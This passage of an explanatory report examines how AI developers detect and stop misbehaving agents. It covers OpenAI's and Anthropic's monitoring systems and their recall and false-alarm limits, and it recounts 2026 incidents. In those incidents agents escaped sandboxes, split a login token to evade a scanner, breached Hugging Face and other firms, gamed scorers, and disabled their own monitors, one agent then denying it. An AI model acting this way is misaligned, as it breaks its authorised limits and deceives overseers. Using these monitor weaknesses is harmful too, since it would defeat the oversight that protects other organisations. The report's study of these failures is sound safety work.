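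Thorstad also warns that the technical solutions researchers have proposed carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models perform worse. Customers would notice if an agent gave up on difficult jobs or mistook an ambiguous remark for an order to stop, so developers have a commercial reason not to push this training very far. Ending the process or revoking credentials does not make the model perform worse, which is another reason for customers to rely mainly on those methods.

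### A payment that has already gone out

An agent can be stopped successfully but too late. Gulf News gives a hypothetical case in which stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. Suppose a manufacturer's agent pays suppliers. It reads an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the bank details, and it instructs the company's payment system to send £40,000 to that account. An accountant who notices five minutes later can stop the agent, but the payment may still go through.

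She could tell the agent to stop, and it might obey at once. She could also end its process or have its credentials revoked. Any of these would prevent the next bad payment, but the payment system accepted the two o'clock instruction while the agent's credentials were valid, and can carry it out without further input from the agent.

If the £40,000 payment is still waiting for approval or for the evening's batch, someone can cancel it in the payment system. If the bank has received it but hasn't completed it, the company can ask the bank to stop it. If it has gone through, the company has to try to get the money back, and may fail. The accountant therefore needs to contact whoever runs the payment system at the same time as she stops the agent, and knowing beforehand who that is helps a great deal.

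A soft stop, which lets the agent finish work in progress, could let it send a payment it was still preparing. A hard stop could interrupt the agent after it has paid a genuine supplier but before it has marked the invoice as paid. If staff then restore the agent to its state before the stop, it may find the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again. MuleSoft promises that a restored agent needs no manual data repair, but that promise covers only the agent, not the bank account. Gulf News advises businesses to check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting anything, and to agree in advance who may approve a restart.

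It also recommends narrower permissions. An agent that reviews invoices does not need permission to release money or change a supplier's bank details. If the manufacturer's agent had only been able to prepare the payment, a person would have had to send the £40,000, and the accountant would have had more than five minutes to notice the new account number.

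## Alarms and pauses inside the laboratory

Unlike the manufacturer in that example, which depended on a bank to get its money back, a developer that uses agents for its own research needs almost no outside help to stop them. It controls the weights, the servers, the agent's program and the network, so it can stop a run quickly once somebody decides to. Noticing a problem is harder, because agents produce far more text than staff can read and some work for days at a time.

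### What the developers had in 2025

Under safety policies such as Anthropic's, executives judge a model's dangers after weeks of testing. But if a training run starts attacking other computers on a Saturday night, someone on duty needs the authority to stop it that night. OpenAI's rules for such emergencies seem to have been inadequate. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company promises "clearer rules" on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

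OpenAI relied heavily on monitors, automated systems that read a model's actions or reasoning and raise an alert when they detect trouble. Many of them read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that watching only a model's actions and final outputs worked far less well than reading its chain of thought. This is probably because the same action can serve different purposes. An agent that lists the users of a server may be fixing a fault or looking for an account to take over, and its reasoning often shows which. OpenAI found that models became easier to monitor as they reasoned at greater length, though monitors still missed things.

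Before July 2026, OpenAI used monitors where it thought the risk was highest. They covered many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not every run that used tools. They were also not running on the evaluations in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic estimated how much harm its models could do from inside a company. It found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a catastrophe, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The estimate covered both Anthropic's internal use of the models and its customers' use. Anthropic published detailed figures on its monitoring in February 2026, alongside a later model.

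Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also dealt with the use of AI in AI research. A passage from it, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), describes the risk as misuse of models that can speed up AI progress, which could lead to "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. The passage doesn't cover how staff would detect an agent misbehaving during a run, or who would stop it.

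### From a detector to a pause

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI described a new monitoring system with several stages. A model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes many internal numbers along the way. The system uses small detectors called activation classifiers to inspect these numbers at every token. They have an advantage over a monitor that only reads the chain of thought, because they don't depend on what the model writes down. But a detector that runs on every token has to use little compute, and such detectors tend to be crude.

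The detectors therefore pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and become more sophisticated at each stage. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags an activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

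This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is probably its best feature. An engineer who is unsure doesn't have to persuade a manager that the danger is real, because being unsure is enough reason to pause. However, the rule is only an instruction to staff. OpenAI describes no mechanism that pauses a run automatically if nobody answers the page within the half hour.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools, including everyday work. OpenAI called this "universal monitoring" of Astra's agentic uses, according to Axios. The rules don't cover weaker models or runs without tools. Excluding runs without tools makes some sense, because a model that can only write text cannot reach other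 systems by itself.

The cut-off at Sol's level is riskier because OpenAI has to know how capable a model is before it can apply the rule. If it underestimates a new model, as it did with the one behind the July break-in, the rule might not apply.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights), though the share varies a lot between workloads. If agents in a training run kept 1,000 chips busy with inference, monitoring them would take the equivalent of about 200 more. A company that accepts this much extra computing is taking the problem seriously, but it also has a standing reason to narrow the coverage when chips are short or a competitor is close behind.

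OpenAI says that if the system had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but during its investigation OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. The improved monitor ought to catch the same incident again and may do less well on a new one.

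### What an agent can do in an hour

If the alert takes the full 30 minutes and staff then use their full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions before anyone is alerted and 360 before the pause. A hundred such agents would take 36,000 before the pause. Staff can pause earlier if the evidence is clear. But the clock starts only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so these totals exclude anything the agents did before then.

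Most of the hour goes to investigating and deciding what to do. OpenAI's Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to stop a run, in which time the same agent could take three or four more actions. The obvious way to save time is to let the monitoring system stop the run without waiting for a person.

OpenAI's post of 26 August describes work towards "tiered responses for misalignment", which depend on how serious the problem is, "with the end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It gave no date for reaching this goal. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote to two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Casar's reply of 2 September dates OpenAI's letter to 31 August, though some reports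 give the date of the reply instead.

At that point people still made the decision (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). Control Room, which a monitoring system can trigger, later provided part of the missing automation. But an automatic stop depends on the monitor that triggers it, and there is less public evidence about the monitors. In his reply, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not addressed reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. He also asked how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how many such events OpenAI's monitors caught, or how many the company learned about another way.

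Someone must also decide when to restart a paused run. Colleagues whose work is waiting may press the engineers who paused it to resume. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, argues that decisions such as how quickly to resume training still belong to the nonprofit that oversees the company. If that is right, the nonprofit has to answer for restarts after a serious incident, even though it cannot realistically review every half-hour alarm.

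### False alarms and missed ones

Developers have good reason to be careful with automatic shutdown. Nearly everything their agents do is harmless, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would raise about 1,009 alarms, and all but nine would be false. If each alarm stopped a run, researchers would needlessly lose work about a thousand times a day, and they would soon ask for the monitor to be switched off or find ways around it.

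The company could make the monitor less sensitive. It might then flag only one harmless action in 100,000, or ten false alarms a day, but catch only five of the ten dangerous actions. No setting removes both kinds of error, so the company has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each dangerous action it catches.

Checking in several stages makes the choice easier. If a stronger investigator reviews the 1,009 alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about ten false alarms remain. If it also wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real ones, about eight of those remain. The company then has about 18 alarms to deal with, nearly half of them real, and has used the expensive investigator on only 1,009 of the million actions. This is presumably why OpenAI built its system in stages. The drawback is that every stage must flag a dangerous action before it reaches a person, so each added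 stage is another chance to miss it.

Frequent false alarms also make the people who check them less careful. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from inside the company. Claude Code usually asks before running a command that the user has not approved in advance. Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because users almost never find anything malicious and stop reviewing carefully. Most users at the company also let Claude Code make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

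An unnecessary pause wastes some computing power and annoys a researcher, who can usually continue afterwards, but a missed break-in may be impossible to reverse. It therefore makes sense to pause readily when the possible harm is severe and leave minor problems to a person, which is roughly what OpenAI means by tiered responses. This works only if the monitor can tell severe problems from minor ones early on, when an attack may consist of little more than a strange file name.

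### What Anthropic's monitor catches

Anthropic's main monitor for its own coding agents reviews their actions after they happen. A copy of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads records of those actions and looks for signs of misaligned behaviour. For more than 90% of employees, it runs on at least one in ten of the agent's code edits and typed commands. Each time, it reads all the actions that led up to that point, so it sees well over a tenth of the total. A harmful action early in a long session therefore has a good chance of being reviewed, but for the last action in a session the chance may be as low as one in ten.

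The monitor flags about 10,000 cases a week. A smaller model removes common kinds of false alarm and summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 of the full records each week, or one for every 500 flags, so human decisions depend largely on the smaller model filtering and summarising accurately.

Anthropic tested how often the monitor recognised sabotage, a measure called recall, on four sets of examples:

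| Examples | Number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial records of subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by researchers from a training programme | 46 | 98% |
| Real records that staff edited to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

These are good results, but Anthropic calls the evaluation an early pilot. The evaluation tested only the monitor, without the smaller model that discards common false alarms. It did not test the whole chain from an agent's action to a person's response, or how well staff investigate what they find. The edited real records are the closest to actual work, but there were only five, which is too few to conclude much from.

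Axios reports much worse figures. It writes that, according to Anthropic, the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. It also reports that 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten monitoring trials, and that the monitor caught only eight every time. If each attack went through ten trials, 50% cannot be the average detection rate in that test. The monitor would have had 400 chances to catch an attack. The eight attacks it caught every time account for 80 catches. It must have caught each of the 12 attacks in between one to nine times, which adds 12 to 108 catches. The average rate would therefore be between 23% and 47%.

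The 50% figure matches the share of attacks that the monitor caught at least once (20 out of 40), but Axios does not explain the figure, and it could come from a different test. If it is that share, it overstates the monitor's performance, because a real agent's action might get only one review. The average per trial is therefore more useful.

Neither figure appears in the monitoring sections of Anthropic's February report. They may come from a later version, since METR (2026) reviewed drafts from 11 February and 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second. The figures of 91% and less than 50% could both be accurate, because a monitor can do well on ordinary attacks and badly on attacks designed to be hard. Its recall therefore means little without a description of the test. Axios also reports that outside testing by METR found several previously unknown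 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system, some of which now have patches.

Anthropic argues that most routes to a catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, and that a handful of clearly detected attempts could lead it to remove the model from important work or watch it much more closely. Its case therefore doesn't depend on catching every attempt. A simple calculation supports this for repeated sabotage. If an agent tampered with ten experiments, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, Anthropic would catch at least one about 65% of the time, and staff could then search for the others.

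This argument is much weaker for a fast attack. An agent that breaks into another company's servers can do serious damage in one night, and a researcher who reads a summary the following week cannot stop it. Anthropic has faster controls, including sandboxes and monitors that block some risky actions, but they cover only some of its Claude Code agents. The report's section on responding to alarms sets no deadline comparable to OpenAI's 30 minutes. It says staff weigh several factors when deciding how much effort to put into investigating strange behaviour. According to Axios, Anthropic has focused more on whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

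The monitor may also miss deliberately poor work because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. Anthropic points out that this can happen when it is obvious how to do the work badly. Rewarding a model in training for satisfying the monitor could make this worse, because the model might learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 4.6 directly against any of these monitors.

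As of February 2026, neither the monitors nor employees had found actions in real use that would contribute significantly to the dangers Anthropic had listed. That is reassuring only to the extent that the monitors work. This information may be out of date, because Anthropic issued a newer risk report in August, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Congress has sought a count of actual events, but Anthropic did not say how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar.

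### The model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

OpenAI had tried automatic pauses on a smaller scale before August. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff limited access to the model. They then observed behaviour that the tests before its internal release had not revealed, and OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use.

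In one case, OpenAI had given the model a task from a public competition, which was to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model instead followed the competition's own instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this stage, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and used it to publish its result. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it by quickly closing the submission, because other competitors had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

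In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token in the model's code. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to its user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

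A control that checks one action at a time can easily miss a token split into pieces, because each piece looks harmless. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session automatically. The user then gets an alert, reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. In the August procedure, by contrast, the agent keeps running until staff decide to pause it, so an agent that needs an hour to escape its sandbox could get out before they act.

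The earlier design's weakness is that the user decides whether to resume. A researcher whose experiment has just stopped has an interest in calling the alarm false, and may not be a security expert. OpenAI's later procedure brings in its safety and security teams, which is better for serious cases. A natural combination would pause the agent automatically and let those teams decide whether to restart it.

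OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, turned the observed failures into new tests, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. It reports that they caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and that those they missed were all low-severity, but it gives no numbers. OpenAI adds that the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing in every replay, so some of the improvement could be chance.

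Some of the misses sound more serious than OpenAI's label suggests. In one, the model tried, without good reason, to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

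On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model and for its candour, but objected that the company had mostly improved its ability to catch the model, which still tended to put its task ahead of its instructions. He thinks monitoring is reasonable as one layer of defence but not as a lasting answer to a model that keeps trying to get around its limits, because its successors will be better at getting around them. He would have locked the model out permanently, as he would an employee who repeatedly broke into restricted systems.

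OpenAI also worked on the model's behaviour, and it learned of these failures only because it let staff use the model under observation. These points only partly answer the objection. The replay shows that the safeguards stopped more bad actions, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the retrained model still attempted them. That figure would be a better guide to the next model, because a monitor that catches 95% of attempts misses 5 if the model makes 100 attempts and 25 if it makes 500.

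## How the brakes performed in the incidents of 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, had much less supervision than the model OpenAI withdrew from its own staff. The break-in is the best documented case of a developer having to stop its own agents in an emergency. Someone had to notice the trouble, someone had to decide to act, and the stop had to work. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates and times (in UTC) to judge how the company did on all three.

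### Six weeks of warnings

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's network. At 18:24 on 26 May, agents in training first used that server to reach the internet. Agents had also been leaving messages for one another on the server since 12 May, although OpenAI intended most of them to work alone. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May.

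On Saturday 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. The scan may not have alarmed them because such activity is expected in a hacking evaluation, though OpenAI's own network was not part of the exercise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

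The agents then sent so much traffic through the package server that it went down late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on Sunday 5 July and found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the server. Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. They restarted the hacking evaluations on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

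The repair addressed a weakness in the server but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the server, and now gave that model the same kind of task again. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Two groups of staff had already seen the board, the team in late May and the responders in June, so OpenAI approved the restart without combining what its staff knew.

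### Eight days from the breach to the alarm

At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers. By 16:07 they were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters of machines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, so it must have detected them on about the day they got in.

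Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose agents they were. It cancelled the stolen credentials and asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's machine that they were using as a base. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent that lost its access mistook the error for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

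Many of the agents had already stopped by then, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process killed them, because they had shown no sign of expecting to run out of budget together, but it did not examine the ends of their records. OpenAI's timeline lists no deliberate stop before 19 July. If a technical fault or a routine limit stopped the agents, it slowed the attack that weekend more than any deliberate action by OpenAI.

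The remaining runs continued after access to Hugging Face was lost, and over the following days agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tool flagged an unusual use of credentials on the package server at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at the company's San Francisco headquarters. This was a new intrusion into OpenAI's systems, and responders did not connect it with Hugging Face until the following day. They began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 UTC. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and had taken control of a machine underneath their sandbox.

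| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First unintended internet access (26 May) to the alarm of 19 July | 54 days |
| Alert about the network scan (27 June) to the first stops of 19 July | 22 days |
| Restart of the evaluations (7 July) to renewed internet access | Less than a day |
| Breach of Hugging Face (11 July) to the alarm | 8 days |
| Breach of Hugging Face to OpenAI linking it to its own agents (20 July) | 9 days |
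| Alarm to the first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alarm to the shutdown of the last copy found (29 July) | 10 days |

OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem in May and June, so the 54 days are how long a warning took to lead to a lasting stop. In the eight days after the breach, OpenAI more plainly failed to notice what was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is true of those eight days. But better monitoring would not have been enough on 27 June, when the run continued even though the tool worked and the responders understood what it had found.

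Stopping also took OpenAI longer than one might expect from a company that controls its own servers. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six sets of programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. That day OpenAI also blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job using that family of internal models and had locked away the weights, but it then found a little-used version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations by type across the company. Its responders in July evidently had nothing like Control Room and had to search for what they wanted to stop.

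### Why the monitors did not help

OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. It had also switched off the filters that protect its public models, so that the test would measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to remove filters that block answers, but not to go without monitors, which can read an agent's reasoning without lowering its score.

The agents' reasoning and messages contained plenty that a monitor could have flagged. OpenAI's blog post on the incident quotes one agent reasoning that it was "attacking third-party HF [Hugging Face] using leaked token" and that this might be outside the intended scope. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's machines, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted permission on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

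OpenAI later took the system that reviews risky actions in its coding product and tested it on records of the incident. In these preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In a separate evaluation, the models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software of a public product. OpenAI therefore already had controls in its products that would probably have helped, but it had not applied them to the test of its unreleased model.

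OpenAI's claim that its present monitoring system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But the alert of 27 June gave staff more warning than that, two weeks before the breach, so how staff respond to a page matters at least as much as receiving one. The rule that staff must pause unless they can prove an alarm false is probably the more important change, because the June responders knew their alarm was real. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page within a short time, which would matter most at weekends.

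OpenAI also does not say whether the system it now uses includes the tuning it did with hindsight, or how often the system raises false alarms. A fairer test of the claim would use incidents not used in the tuning and also count the pages sent on days without incidents.

METR estimates that in over 7% of the records it reviewed, an agent had disguised at least one command as another. All the cases it found were small experiments aimed at fooling the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be right if the monitors use a different log from the one METR reviewed. But if an agent can edit the log a monitor relies on, the agent could hide its actions.

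### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They also found that the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The break-in did not help the agents, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

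METR's reconstruction also shows roughly how fast a brake would have to be. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them showed it could read Hugging Face's files. The one-hour limit in OpenAI's new procedure would have prevented most of this if the hour had started on 8 July, when the board appeared. If it had started on the afternoon of 11 July, the agents could have got considerably further before it ended.

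The agents also developed their own brakes, which worked badly. They had conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, and they often obeyed them. But in one case an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Some agents judged the attack unethical and left the board, but the attack continued without them.

OpenAI was unusually open, but it set the limits. It chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything METR read dated from the last week. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. METR describes part of the instructions, in which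 OpenAI told the agents to use only one specified software flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It warns that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading.

METR's remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded, which is the bigger gap for judging the brakes. It also excluded the events in late May and the last six days before the alarm. METR's work is good evidence about what the agents did, but the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

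Some of that account is in dispute. In a letter to Sam Altman of 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and cut off access to the site. If they are right, OpenAI had another warning before the breach and responded by blocking a website while the agents kept running. Blumenthal put these allegations to OpenAI as questions.

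OpenAI has since acknowledged that the problem extended well beyond Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, by 26 September, 69 days after the alarm, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its models might have affected, and it expected to find more. The article also reports that some agents had used public wiki pages as message boards.

### Incidents at other companies

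Anthropic, Meta and Google have all acknowledged that their models got into real computer systems during tests. Tom's Guide reports that all three traced this to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet, so the agents did not have to break out of a sandbox as OpenAI's did. This is less alarming as evidence about the models, but it makes such incidents harder to notice, because a team that believes its test is offline has little reason to watch for internet traffic.

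In Anthropic's case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 was following setup instructions that named nonexistent software. It created a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner had installed the package, and the agent used credentials it obtained there to enter the company's infrastructure. PyPI removed the package quickly, but that did not stop the agent, which evidently ran long enough to use the stolen credentials.

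Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had breached another company during a hacking test. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had given the model internet access by mistake, and the model changed the other company's internal systems. Meta stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta hasn't named the company or explained what the model changed, so outsiders can't judge how much damage it did.

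Two incidents in October involved agents that outside researchers were running. In the first, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents behave when a task is impossible. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. The agents had been told that the problems came from an Epoch AI benchmark, and on 20 October about 40 of them began probing Epoch AI's live website. According to AndreyEx's Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

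Epoch AI noticed the activity and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had prepared, or more than three requests a second. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy, found the real server's address and went back to it. When a block closed the direct route, they tried others. The activity had been noticed and the researchers could have ended the runs, but they instead changed what the agents could reach and left them running with an instruction never to give up.

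The other October case took longer to notice. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) describes an agent that a security researcher was testing on hacking benchmarks. The agent first entered an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a software company, on 25 October. WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when the agent retrieved records in bulk and the number of queries jumped, and removed public access to the tool the same day. It disclosed the breach on 2 November, but it only learned that an AI agent was responsible because the researcher came forward.

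The table leaves out Meta's and Google's incidents, where the known failure was the open test environment and not a brake.

| Incident | Who acted first | Time from first intrusion to that action | What they stopped | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI acted six days later | 2 days | The agents' access, and later OpenAI's runs | Deciding before the breach, noticing after it |
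| Anthropic's package | PyPI | About an hour | Distribution of the package | Probably noticing, at Anthropic |
| Epoch AI's website, October | Epoch AI | Unclear | Little, because agents found other routes | Stopping |
| WorkOS, October | WorkOS | 5 days | Public access to the sales tool | Noticing |

In all four cases, someone other than the people running the agents acted first. This is partly because incidents that developers catch early are less likely to become public, so the table probably makes developers look worse than they are. But it is also because detection in at least two cases depended on how much load the agents caused. WorkOS noticed its intruder when traffic jumped, and OpenAI investigated its package server in July after the agents had overloaded it. An agent that generated less traffic could have gone on for longer in both places.

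### Agents that switched off their monitors

OpenAI responded to the July failure by monitoring far more of its work, but in October it ran into a problem with that approach. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that agents on two internal coding jobs switched off or weakened the systems meant to catch them misbehaving. One of the agents later denied it. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off. It does not yet know whether the models were following their instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring.

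The explanation matters for how OpenAI trains its next models, but it doesn't change the risk to the brake. A monitor that has been off since Friday produces the same empty list of alerts as one that has found nothing wrong. The agent's denial shows that staff cannot find out whether a monitor is running by asking the agent. They need a separate system, which the agent cannot access, to check whether each monitor is running and pause the job if it isn't.

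## How outside assessors and lawmakers judge the developers' ability to stop their systems

OpenAI can build a separate system to check that its monitors are running, but customers and governments cannot inspect it. They depend on what a developer publishes or chooses to tell them, unless a law entitles them to more.

The *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, assessed eight developers using a questionnaire and public evidence gathered up to 8 November. A panel of eight AI researchers and governance experts then graded the developers.

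The index covers emergency brakes in two places. One of its 35 indicators is whether a company has published plans to monitor and control misaligned models internally. The questionnaire separately asks companies which parts of an emergency response they have in place.

### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The questionnaire lists five items, and a company ticks the ones it has. To claim a rollback capability, it must be able to return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and must have tested this successfully in the past year, including on models its own staff use. A similar item, with the same testing requirement, covers the ability to tighten safeguards or switch off a feature such as web browsing worldwide. The other three are a full live drill in the past year, round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular dangers such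 as biological weapons, and a written plan that names an incident commander, sets a threshold for acting and includes a 24-hour duty roster.

These are good questions because a company can't truthfully tick the first two boxes just by owning the right software. The mention of models used by staff also proved important in July 2026, when OpenAI needed ten days to find and shut down the last running copy of one family of internal models.

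Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, ticked all five boxes. But Future of Life Institute staff found no published formal plan, so outsiders have only the company's word. The claims may well be true, since a company with customers in many countries has commercial reasons to be able to undo a bad update.

OpenAI ticked none of the questionnaire's boxes and instead wrote that it could quickly roll back models worldwide and restrict what they do, citing the GPT-4o rollback as proof. It also described formal incident plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. A rollback in a real incident is better evidence than a ticked box, but this one took longer than the questionnaire's 12-hour limit and involved a public product. OpenAI did not mention a drill. It had people on call in June 2026, and they advised letting the hacking evaluation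 continue.

Anthropic referred the institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy and its transparency pages. In the policy then in force, Anthropic promised rehearsals, but that promise does not show that one had taken place. Google DeepMind and xAI returned the questionnaire, but the index shows no answer from either to this question. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not return it.

| Company | Public plans to monitor and control models in-house | Answer on emergency response | Grade for existential safety |
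|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No control plan; promises a safety case once a model can do a junior AI researcher's job | Points to its published policies | D |
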